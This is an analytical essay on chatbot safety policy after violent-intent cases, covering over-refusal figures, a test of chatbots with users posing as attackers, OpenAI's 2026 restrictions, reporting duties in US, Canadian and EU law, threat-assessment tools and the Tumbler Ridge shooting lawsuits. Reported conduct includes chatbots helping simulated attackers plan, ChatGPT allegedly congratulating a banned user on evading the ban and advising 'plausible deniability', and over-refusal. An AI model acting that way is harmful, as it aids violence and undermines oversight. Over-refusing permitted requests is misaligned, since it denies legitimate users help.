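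Safety and over-refusal are less closely linked in later models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reports that the model responded safely to more than 99% of single requests that broke its policies and refused 0.02% of harmless requests on sensitive topics. Anthropic has since released several stronger models. The Sonnet 4.5 figures come from Anthropic's own prompts, many of which are probably easier than the hard part of OR-Bench, so they don't show how far over-refusal has fallen on difficult cases.

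Small test sets can also miss a problem. If a model refuses none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, its true refusal rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three used earlier for missed conversations. With only 25 prompts of each type, one refusal changes that type's refusal rate by four percentage points. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot refuses history teachers needs to test it on hundreds of their prompts.

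Age also complicates scoring, because a reply that is right for a 14-year-old may be an over-refusal for an adult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sensibly evaluates replies to users under 18 separately from replies to other challenging prompts.

### Tests with users who signal violent intent

Results look much worse when testers pose as someone planning an attack. For *Killer Apps* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots in late 2025. Researchers posing as teenagers showed signs of distress and an interest in violence, then asked about targets and weapons. Their 18 scenarios, half set in the United States and half in Ireland, included school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues.

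Across more than 700 responses, the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases. Claude refused 68% of the time and Snapchat's My AI refused 54% of the time. The other eight usually helped, including ChatGPT, which did so in 61% of cases.

OpenAI called the method flawed and said it had since updated its model. Some of the help consisted of facts anyone could look up, such as an address or general advice about rifles. That is a weak defence here, because under OpenAI's own policy the model should refuse even general information once intent is clear. It would be a good defence if the user had given no sign of violence. The disagreement is over how clear the intent was, since a user who asks about past shootings and then about a school has implied an intent without stating it.

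The study also included no harmless users, so a chatbot that refused everything would have scored perfectly. It tested models that companies have mostly replaced, so its percentages don't describe today's chatbots, but they do show that a model can do very well on single harmful requests and still fail when the intent is in one message and the request in another. OpenAI has since trained ChatGPT to connect the two, and its own tests showed the gains described earlier.

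In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, published an *AI Index* based on more than 25,000 chats with six models. The index scored the models from 0 to 100 on how well they recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist material. Claude scored 80 and Grok 21. Because the index gives credit for countering such material, a model that politely declined to discuss it might score lower than one that explained what was wrong with it.

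A better test would use pairs of harmful and harmless conversations, like those suggested earlier for training detectors. For example, testers could complain about a colleague in one chat and mention a job interview in the other, then ask for the same building's opening hours in both. The company could then report how often the chatbot helped in the harmful conversations and how often it refused in the harmless ones.

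### OpenAI's restrictions of October 2026

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced several changes to ChatGPT's replies in a post that also covered its referral count and a planned safety report. The limits on past mass attacks apply to everyone. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will refuse to reconstruct attacks and avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm different attacks caused, but people can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities and how to spot warning signs.

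This moves back towards refusing by topic. OpenAI will withhold the details even if they are easy to find elsewhere, so the policy can't be based mainly on how much an answer adds to someone's ability to cause harm. Its more likely purpose is to avoid encouraging imitation. Some attackers study their predecessors and want to outdo them, and a ranking of attacks by number of deaths would serve that interest without teaching any technique.

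ChatGPT will also be more cautious with information that someone could misuse if a user's recent chats contain warning signs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). For example, if a user wrote last week about hurting a former colleague and asks today how door-badge readers work, ChatGPT might give a vaguer answer than it would give someone without that history. OpenAI didn't define the warning signs and said it was still working on how to recognise them reliably.

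If the system misreads a short story as a warning sign, the writer may get weaker answers for days without knowing why. The notes that carry such signs between chats are fairly accurate but not perfect, averaging 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI. The company also found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats when the notes were present. This is reassuring about ordinary users, but people who write about violence for a living are a small group and could get worse answers without affecting the average. Telling users that an earlier chat has limited the answer would let them correct a misreading.

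Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI gave no figures for the automatic ending of chats or the account pauses that can follow. Because chats are ended automatically, the false positive rate matters more than it does for flags that a person will check. A temporary pause is at least easier to undo than a ban.

OpenAI has tightened ChatGPT's limits for teenagers. Existing rules bar help with violence and restrict help that could lead teenagers to weapons, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) explains. The new rules also reduce the practical information teenagers can get about weapons and security systems, even when the chat seems harmless. A 16-year-old who hunts with her father or is doing a school project on locks will get less help. Teenagers can still ask about preventing violence or get help talking to a trusted adult.

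These limits work only if ChatGPT correctly identifies teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute found in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which drew on more than 4,000 prompts, that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when testers said they were 13. OpenAI disputed the assessment, saying that much of the testing may have ended before parental controls were fully active. That objection applies more to the institute's findings about parental alerts than to those about age prediction. OpenAI says it has strengthened age prediction but has given no figures for how often the system misclassifies people.

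### What the limits cost researchers, teachers and survivors

Researchers, teachers and survivors will get less from ChatGPT under the rule on past attacks than from a good newspaper archive. A researcher who asks it to compare how attackers got their guns may be studying whether background checks work. A teacher may want an accurate timeline for a lesson on how police responded, and a survivor may want to understand what was happening elsewhere in the building.

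OpenAI can reasonably reply that these users can still find the details in the archive, though less conveniently. But an attacker can use the archive too, so the easier the details are to find, the less the rule protects anyone. The best argument for the rule is that a chatbot, unlike an archive, can gather scattered details, compare them and answer follow-up questions for as long as a fixated user wants. That argument is plausible, but OpenAI has published no evidence that limiting such answers reduces fixation or violence.

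Narrowing the rule would have few drawbacks. ChatGPT could discuss in general how attackers obtained weapons, with figures across many cases, while still refusing to retrace one attacker's steps. It could also help with a court judgment or inquiry report that the user supplies, without adding information from other sources. For researchers who need more, OpenAI could offer access through universities that verify their identities. Survivors are harder to accommodate, since nobody should have to prove they were shot at before asking a question. For them, the most useful response may be a short factual account and a link to the official inquiry.

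### Whether warnings and redirection work

Much of the best evidence on warnings comes from attempts to deter people from viewing illegal sexual images. In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2022) built a fake website and randomly assigned 419 men who tried to enter it to see a warning or none. Nearly three-quarters of those who saw no warning clicked to enter. The share was closer to half among those who saw the most effective warnings, which were about the law and the police rather than the harm done.

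Milder prompts have smaller effects. In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022), Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico tested a message asking Twitter users to think again before posting something offensive. Users cancelled 9% of the prompted posts and revised 22%. Over the whole experiment, users who could receive the prompt posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than users who couldn't.

Getting people to accept help is harder than getting them to stop. In a trial between 2022 and 2023, Pornhub's British site showed a warning and a simple chatbot to people searching for sexual images of children. Researchers at the University of Tasmania found that such searches fell during the trial and that most people who triggered the warning did not search again in that session. But millions of warnings led to only about 490 visits to a confidential helpline's website and 68 calls or chats. The trial had no control group,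 so other changes on the site may explain part of the fall in searches.

Evidence on redirecting extremists is weaker still. The Redirect Method, which Google's Jigsaw unit developed with partners, shows people who search for extremist material adverts that lead to videos arguing against it. Helmus and Klein (2018) evaluated American campaigns in a RAND Corporation report, *Assessing Outcomes of Online Campaigns Countering Violent Extremism*. People clicked on the adverts about as often as on commercial ones, but Helmus and Klein couldn't tell from the data whether the videos changed anyone's mind. Carthy, Doody and colleagues (2020) reviewed 19 studies of counter-narratives and found improvements in some risk factors, such as hostility towards other groups, but no clear effect on intent to act violently.

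A chatbot may do better than a video because it can answer the particular argument a user makes. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is encouraging because many violent movements rely on conspiracy theories. But the participants were paid and had agreed to the discussion, and probably few of them were close to violence. Some threats also come from personal anger, such as anger at an ex-wife, rather than from a theory the chatbot could refute.

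The warning trials are also a poor match for chat because the researchers wanted to stop people from clicking to enter the fake website, whereas the aim in chat is to prevent an attack, not messages about one. A user who stops after a warning may have given up the plan, or may only have stopped telling the chatbot about it, in which case the company has lost its best chance of noticing the plan. A warning that mentions the police could also deter a person who was looking for someone to talk to.

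Companies could test this by randomly assigning users who express anger but no plan to see either a warning or a calmer offer of help. They could count how many users accept the help, return to the subject or open another account. OpenAI is already trying a related approach in another area. Its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announces interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. The results would be useful, particularly if OpenAI kept a comparison group.

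No company could measure whether a better warning reduces attacks. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 warned users would otherwise attack someone and that a better message halved that number. A trial would need about 470,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would also have to find out what each user later did.

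## What the law permits and requires

A company considering referring a user to the police needs to know whether the law allows it, whether the law ever requires it, and whether victims can sue if the company stays silent. The answers can differ within one country. The table gives the answers as of early December 2026 for threats of violence typed in a private chat.

| | May the company tell the police? | Must it? | Can victims sue if it doesn't? |
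|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, in an emergency | No federal duty | Undecided, with cases pending in California and Florida |
| Canada | Yes, in an emergency | No, and a bill now before Parliament would add guidelines but no express duty | Undecided |
| European Union | Yes, within data protection law | Yes, if the chatbot is a hosting service, which is unsettled | Depends on national law |

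### The American emergency exception

The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prohibits companies that carry or store other people's electronic messages from disclosing the contents. One exception, 18 U.S.C. § 2702(b)(8), lets a provider give them to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Van Dort points out in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that OpenAI's policy on disclosing user data follows this wording. She adds that neither the Act nor any other US law requires a company to report a credible threat.

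The exception doesn't require a named target or proof of a crime. But the words "emergency" and "without delay" suggest that the danger must be fairly close. Someone who writes that he will attack his old school when he is old enough to buy a rifle may be dangerous without creating an emergency today. OpenAI's relaxed criteria don't require a user to have mentioned timing, so they fit the exception less closely than its old ones did. However, a company can honestly believe that there is an emergency without knowing the date.

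The Act also defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local agency in the United States, so the exception does not clearly cover a direct call to foreign police. That may be one reason OpenAI told the FBI rather than the Brazilian police about the farmer in Brazil.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to chatbots. The Act covers services that let people send and receive messages, and services that store or process data for the public. ChatGPT fits the second description fairly well. However, the Act protects data held by the second kind of service only if the provider is not authorised to access the contents for purposes other than storage or processing, so chats that a company uses to train its models may not be protected.

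OpenAI had argued that the Act was a reason to keep the Tumbler Ridge chat logs sealed. On 3 December 2026, California judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She also found that OpenAI had not shown that it could not itself consent to disclosure, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) explains. Consent could matter a great deal, because the Act allows the intended recipient of a message to agree to its disclosure, and someone who writes to ChatGPT is arguably writing to OpenAI.

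The order concerned sealing, and OpenAI had the burden of justifying secrecy, so the order doesn't establish that chatbots are outside the Act. If a later court rules that they are, companies will find it easier to refer users to the police, because they won't need to rely on one of the Act's exceptions. Users will lose some protection, because the Act will no longer stop a company from volunteering their chats to the police when there is no emergency. The company's privacy policy and other privacy laws may still prevent this.

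### The duty to report child abuse material

Under federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A), a provider that obtains actual knowledge of child sexual abuse material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes reports to the police. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time. The law does not require providers to search for the material.

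Van Dort proposes a similar system for threats, in which companies would send serious threats to a tipline and experts would decide whether to pass them to the police. One advantage is that the machinery exists and companies already know how to use it. But threats are harder to assess than abuse images. A trained reviewer can usually recognise an abuse image on sight, and possessing one is generally a crime whatever the owner plans to do, whereas a sentence about killing a former boss may be neither a crime nor a plan. The tipline's experts would have to make the same prediction that company reviewers make now, from the same transcript, unless the law also gave them access to police or medical records.

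### What Tarasoff required of therapists

A court can create a duty without a statute, and the best-known example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. Prosenjit Poddar had told a psychologist at a university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out who she was. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

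People ordinarily have no legal duty to control another person's actions or to warn possible victims. The court made an exception because a therapist has a special relationship with a patient. If a therapist concludes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, or should have concluded it by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The duty can require more than a report, since the psychologist in this case had already told the police.

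California's legislature later narrowed the rule. A therapist now risks liability only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can avoid liability by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Other states differ, and some allow but don't require therapists to give a warning.

A narrow duty to warn for AI companies might apply only after an employee has read a conversation and recognised a serious threat against an identifiable person. The argument for it is that the company then knows something the victim doesn't, often knows who the user is, and can easily pass the information on. Users also confide in chatbots much as they might in a therapist, and companies benefit from that. The usual objection to requiring therapists to disclose threats is that they owe their patients confidentiality,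 but this objection is weaker here because chatbot companies have no such professional duty.

One argument against extending to AI companies the part of *Tarasoff* about what a therapist should have concluded is that chat reviewers have no comparable relationship with the user. A therapist has met the patient, can ask another question and can arrange treatment, while a reviewer may see a transcript for five minutes. The extension would also be risky because there is no established profession of chat reviewers whose standards a court could apply. After an attack, almost any flag that nobody opened would look like something the company should have noticed.

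Limiting the duty to what staff actually know solves that problem but lets the company avoid liability by having staff read fewer conversations. A legislature could require some review, but it would then be ordering companies to read private chats. The narrower duty might also do little for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. Public reports about the banned account describe scenarios of gun violence, but it isn't clear that the user had threatened anyone identifiable.

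### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Seven families sued OpenAI in federal court in California on 29 April 2026 (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*). Thirty more plaintiffs later brought the number of claims to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 21 September, seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

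The suits make two kinds of claim, and OpenAI's main defence answers only one of them well. The plaintiffs say the company should have told the police about the account it banned. OpenAI replies that it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. This argument is strong under existing law, because a court would have to extend *Tarasoff* to impose that duty on OpenAI.

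The plaintiffs also say that ChatGPT contributed to the attack through its dangerous design and by giving help that amounted to aiding and abetting. This claim doesn't depend on a special relationship, because people can be liable in negligence for harm that their own conduct helped to cause. OpenAI disputes the facts, accusing the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. It says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

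Those counts do not show what ChatGPT wrote when it didn't refuse. After the ban, the shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). If many of the refusals came from that account, the counts may even help the plaintiffs, who can ask why the refusals didn't lead to a review.

In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It also argued that any legal action belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). A Canadian court would probably apply Canadian negligence law and would not have to follow *Tarasoff*. The motion that denies a duty to warn became public on 7 December, some weeks after OpenAI filed it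 (IT之家, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on either argument.

OpenAI is defending suits in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It has told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A widow who says ChatGPT helped plan the attack has argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

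Even if a court recognises a duty, plaintiffs will normally have to prove that a report would probably have prevented the attack, which is hard to do in any one case. A company can take a 10% chance that a referral succeeds into account when setting policy, but a plaintiff who could show only a 10% chance that a report would have prevented the attack would usually lose.

### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's private-sector privacy law allows but doesn't require a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. If the person the information concerns is alive, the company must tell them about the disclosure in writing without delay, which could be a problem when that person is the suspect. A separate provision allows disclosures to the authorities about suspected crimes.

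*Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, would add duties for large chatbot services. It covers publicly available services that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship. ChatGPT would probably qualify, even though many people use it only for work. The government has not yet set the number of users above which the duties apply, and it could also designate a smaller service that poses a significant risk.

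Section 51 applies when a user talks of suicide, plans to self-harm, or says they intend to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. The service must then immediately interrupt the interaction and direct the user to crisis services. These must suit the situation, be available at that moment, and let the user speak to a human.

The section does not require an imminent threat, an identifiable target or a credible plan, which is sensible because the response it requires is so mild. A villain's threats in a user's novel wouldn't trigger it, because the intention has to be the user's own. Finding a suitable service to refer people to may be harder. A helpline that closes at night would not satisfy the section, and a suicide helpline may not be appropriate for a man who says he will kill his ex-wife.

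Of the bill's chatbot duties, including section 51, only the disclosure rules in section 58 mention the police. Section 17 would require the new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. Suspicion of a risk is a much lower standard than an imminent and credible threat, but the Commission could narrow it by choosing which circumstances the guidelines cover.

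The bill as introduced doesn't require companies to notify the police, but something close to a duty could develop in two ways. Section 52 would oblige companies to follow any regulations on how to "address situations" in which a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and a future government might try to use it to require reports. Courts might also consider the guidelines when deciding whether a company had been negligent, and a company that had ignored them would then need a good explanation.

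Section 58 requires each service to submit a digital safety plan to the Commission and publish a version of it. The plan must describe the company's criteria and processes, "if any", for notifying the police. It must also give the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances of each. The public version must leave out the circumstances and anything else about a notification that could prejudice a criminal investigation. Because of the words "if any", a company could comply by publicly stating that it has no criteria.

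Under Section 12, nothing in the bill requires a company to search proactively for harmful content. But a service can't interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill unless something recognises that intention. The chatbot could recognise it while answering, without a separate system that scans stored chats or sends them to staff.

Section 49 requires companies to reduce the risk that a chatbot will give users harmful content, which includes incitement to violence and terrorist content. The equivalent duty for social media does not require measures that unreasonably limit users' expression, but section 49 has no such exception. Companies that break the law could face fines of up to 5% of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to the law firm Torys' summary, *Bill C-34* (2026). Because the penalties are large and there is no express limit on refusals, a cautious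 company might make its chatbot refuse too much. Adding the social media exception to section 49 would be a simple improvement.

The bill is still some way from becoming law. By 5 December, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill would then need to pass its remaining stages in the House and the Senate. Much of the debate has been about its ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and its definition of hate speech, so the chatbot sections may get less scrutiny than they deserve.

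Companies would have to wait even longer for the guidelines. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes a Conservative MP who told the House that the government estimates the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to begin issuing rules and guidance. If Parliament passes the bill in spring 2027, the Commission would begin issuing them in 2028 at the earliest.

### European duties and the meaning of hosting

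Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to report information that raises suspicion of a past, ongoing or likely crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. Once aware of such information, the service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which state is concerned, it must inform the authorities of the state where it is established or has its legal representative, or inform Europol, the EU's police agency. The duty covers hosting services of every size, although Van Dort describes it as a duty on large platforms.

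Article 18 of the Digital Services Act doesn't require the danger to be imminent. It can also apply whether or not typing to a machine counts as threatening someone, because the relevant crime can be the planned attack rather than the words. But the Act forbids governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor what users store, so the duty begins only when the company becomes aware of information that suggests a crime. A flag that no one has opened may not count as awareness.

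Article 14(5) of the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content requires hosting services to promptly report terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life. It doesn't cover private chats, but it might apply if a user published a chat or built a custom chatbot that distributed such material.

Both duties depend on whether a chatbot company provides a hosting service, which the Digital Services Act defines as storing information provided by a user at the user's request. The argument that it does is that ChatGPT keeps a history of what users type and upload, and users return to it. The opposing argument is that storage is incidental because people use a chatbot to get answers, and that the company's own model writes half of each conversation, so the service is not much like a web host or a social network.

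The law could treat the user's messages differently from the chatbot's replies. The replies are hard to describe as information provided by the user, but the messages plainly fit that description, and they are what would usually make a reviewer suspect a planned attack. The argument for applying Article 18 to saved messages therefore looks stronger than the argument for treating the whole service as a host. The argument for applying it to temporary chats is weaker, because the user has asked the company not to keep them in the history.

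The EU's highest court does not appear to have settled the matter. Treating ChatGPT's web search as a search engine under the Digital Services Act wouldn't settle it either, because Article 18 applies only to hosting. A company with European users would be prudent to assume that it must report a credible plan once an employee has read it, since it would probably want to report the plan even if the law didn't require it.

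### Whether the law should require reports

The best argument for a statutory duty is that private companies now make these decisions under different standards, which they can change whenever they like. The same message could lead to a police visit on one chatbot and no action on another. A statute could set one standard and let a regulator check whether companies follow it. It would also reduce the influence of commercial interests. British Columbia's allegation that executives overruled safety staff is unproven, but companies do have reasons to avoid disclosing customers' conversations to the police, and a legal duty would give staff a stronger case when a manager is reluctant to report.

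In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes lowering the threshold for reporting users to the authorities. He distinguishes regulating what a chatbot tells people from making companies monitor what people tell it. He worries that a reporting standard for chatbots would spread to emails, text messages and documents in online storage, since technology companies handle almost everything people write. He would require companies to disclose their standards for escalating a case and publish yearly totals of their disclosures to the authorities. If those standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

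Geist's worry about other services is reasonable but not decisive, because Parliament could write a law for chatbots alone, and C-34 expressly exempts private messaging features on social media from its duties. He is less opposed to a common standard than his title suggests. Sections 17 and 58 of the bill would provide much of what he asked for on this issue, though he has criticized its age limits.

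The law professor Robert Diab also argues against a duty to report in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. He acknowledges that Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious transactions, but he thinks AI companies are in a weaker position because they see only fragments of language. A professional who assesses threats also considers a person's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons. Diab observes that the police knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's mental health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had only the chats.

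The missing context shows that a company shouldn't decide alone whether someone is dangerous, but it is a better reason to assess a report carefully than to keep the chats from the police. In Diab's example, the police had the background and OpenAI had the conversations, and a report was the obvious way to bring them together.

Diab's second objection, that a duty would encourage defensive reporting, is harder to answer. If the law fines a company for failing to report but not for reporting harmless people, the company has an incentive to report doubtful cases. Under the expected-cost rule, the fine raises the company's cost of a missed attack but not of a false positive, so its preferred threshold falls. The police then have to sort through the cases, and users who hear about the reporting may stop discussing violent thoughts with chatbots. Experience with other reporting duties offers some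 evidence of how large these effects would be.

An expert body between companies and the police, such as the one Van Dort proposes, would spare some harmless users a police visit. Diab correctly replies that it would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations. But OpenAI and Anthropic already scan conversations without any legal duty to report what they find, so the proposal should be compared with the present system rather than one without scanning. A legal duty to report would, however, make it harder for companies to stop scanning and might push smaller companies to start.

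Diab prefers voluntary standards, which governments would negotiate with each company and develop with police and mental health professionals. These would be quicker to adopt than legislation and easier to correct. But a company can decline to take part, and the public may never learn what participating companies agreed to.

If a legislature wants to impose a duty to report, it should limit the duty to cases where a person has read the conversation and found a serious threat to an identifiable person or place. It should also protect companies that decide in good faith against reporting and record their reasons, because protecting only companies that report would increase defensive reporting. Even this limited duty could discourage companies from having staff read chats. A less risky first step is to require companies to publish their criteria and referral numbers, as C-34 would. The published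 figures would show whether some companies hardly ever report cases that others would.

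## Reviewing flagged conversations and referring them to police

American and Canadian law mostly leaves it to the companies to decide which conversations to refer to the police. Their staff make this decision from a transcript, usually without speaking to the user, and may never learn whether they were right.

### From a flag to a decision

When OpenAI's detector flags an account, reviewers have to decide separately whether the activity breaks the usage policies and whether the user may commit violence. A user who asks for a frightening letter to a landlord breaks the policies but may not be dangerous, while a user who mentions waiting outside his ex-wife's house with a gun may not have asked for anything the policies forbid. A company that treats referral to police as a more severe kind of ban could overlook the second user.

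OpenAI explained in April 2026 that investigators assess the cases its reviewers escalate, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones. Most bans for violence involve only the company and the user, but in a few cases OpenAI also tells someone else.

If OpenAI's systems and reviewers find signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats, parents with a linked account may get an email, text or app notification, but not the conversation. Since May 2026, adults have been able to name a trusted contact, such as a friend, in case they talk about self-harm. If they do, ChatGPT tells them that OpenAI may notify the contact, and a small team aims to review the case within an hour. Any message to the contact leaves out details of the chat.

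Meta's policy is also to alert parents, even when a teenager's intent to self-harm is ambiguous. That is a reasonable rule for notifying a parent but would be a poor one for sending police.

OpenAI has published what a trusted contact will receive and how quickly staff will review the case, but not the structured criteria its investigators use before a referral. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those criteria resemble the tools that professional threat assessors use.

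### What threat assessors look for

TRAP-18, the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, is one of the best-known tools for assessing the risk of extremist violence. The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy developed it for people who might attack alone. Ten of its 18 indicators are longer-term characteristics, such as a personal grievance, an ideology, a mental disorder or a history of violent crime. The other eight are warning behaviours, which call for more urgent attention.

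| Warning behaviour | What it means | What a chat log can show |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | Questions about weapons or places, but not whether the user bought or visited anything |
| Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause that damages the rest of life | The preoccupation, but rarely the damage |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior or as a successor to earlier attackers | Often visible, though role-play can look the same |
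| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, committed to test oneself | Nothing, unless the user mentions it |
| Energy burst | A rise in activity connected with the target | More messages on the subject, but not activity elsewhere |
| Leakage | Telling a third party about the intention to attack | Something similar, though no person has heard it |
| Last resort | Believing that violence is the only option and must come soon | Visible if the user writes about it |
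| Directly communicated threat | Threatening the target or the police beforehand | Usually nothing, unless the user asks for help writing the threat |

A chat log also lacks most of the information an assessor would need to judge the ten characteristics. A user may mention losing a job or seeing a psychiatrist, but the reviewer can't check this against employment, medical or criminal records, or ask the user's family.

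The evidence for TRAP-18 is encouraging but thin. In *The Lone-Actor Terrorist and the TRAP-18*, Meloy and Gill (2016) applied it to 111 lone attackers and plotters from the United States and Europe, and 70% had at least half of the indicators. The study had no comparison group who never planned an attack, so it couldn't measure how often the tool gives false alarms. Meloy, Goodwill and colleagues (2019) later compared 33 attackers with 23 other people who had worried the security services. The pathway, identification, energy burst and last resort indicators were more common among the attackers. But more than half of the people in that comparison were attackers, and the outcomes were already known.

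Older tools for predicting other kinds of violence have been tested on many more people. *Use of Risk Assessment Instruments to Predict Violence and Antisocial Behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples covering almost 25,000 people. The tools designed to predict violence typically rated 92% of the people who later became violent as moderate or high risk, but they gave the same rating to 64% of those who did not. Such a rating multiplies the odds of violence by only about 1.4 (0.92 ÷ 0.64). In a group where 1% of people would become violent, about 1.4% of those rated moderate or high risk would do so. A low rating was more informative, cutting the odds to about a fifth of their original value.

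These tools mostly served prisons and psychiatric services, where assessors usually had files on the person and could often conduct an interview. A company reviewer with only a transcript would probably do worse. The results also suggest that a structured tool may be more useful for dismissing weak cases than for identifying future attackers.

Interviews can help school staff judge how serious a threat is. Under guidelines developed at the University of Virginia, staff talk to the student and to witnesses, then decide whether the threat was transient, such as a burst of anger that the student takes back, or substantive. In a field test, Cornell and colleagues (2004) found that schools resolved about 70% of 188 threats as transient. A person reviewing a flagged chat can't ask the user what they meant. The chatbot could ask, but if the company planned to pass the answer to the police, it would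 be questioning a suspect who thought the conversation was private.

### The account that OpenAI banned

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose 17-year-old owner had described, over several days, scenarios involving gun violence. OPB reported that, according to one lawsuit, the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, according to Mother Jones (2026), and OpenAI banned the account without calling the police.

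An amended complaint filed on 8 December 2026 alleges that OpenAI managers twice rejected the investigation team's recommendation to refer the account to police, partly because of concerns about the company's reputation and valuation, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI denies that motive and says its chief executive, Sam Altman, was not involved in the decision.

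The user then opened a second account on the same device, according to court documents described in NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return, but it didn't discover this account until after the police released the shooter's name, as O'Leary (2026) acknowledged. A shared device is one of the simpler signs that a banned user is back. Families and schools share computers, so it isn't proof, but after a ban for gun violence it should be enough to send the new account to a reviewer.

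The lawsuit quotes ChatGPT congratulating her on getting round the ban and advising her to stay "on this side of plausible deniability". It also quotes ChatGPT telling her that, since nobody had contacted her, the ban was probably routine enforcement and not a report to the police. If the quotations are accurate, the ban did little to restrict her, and the lack of contact afterwards helped to reassure her.

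The plaintiffs allege in their lawsuit that she asked more than 100 questions about explosives and modifying guns and magazines between the ban and the attack. She also played out the attack scenario with ChatGPT dozens of times, according to court filings described in CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026). OpenAI points out in its motion to dismiss that more than 10,000 messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff. This is relevant to whether the company could have identified a target, but a plan can be dangerous before a target is named.

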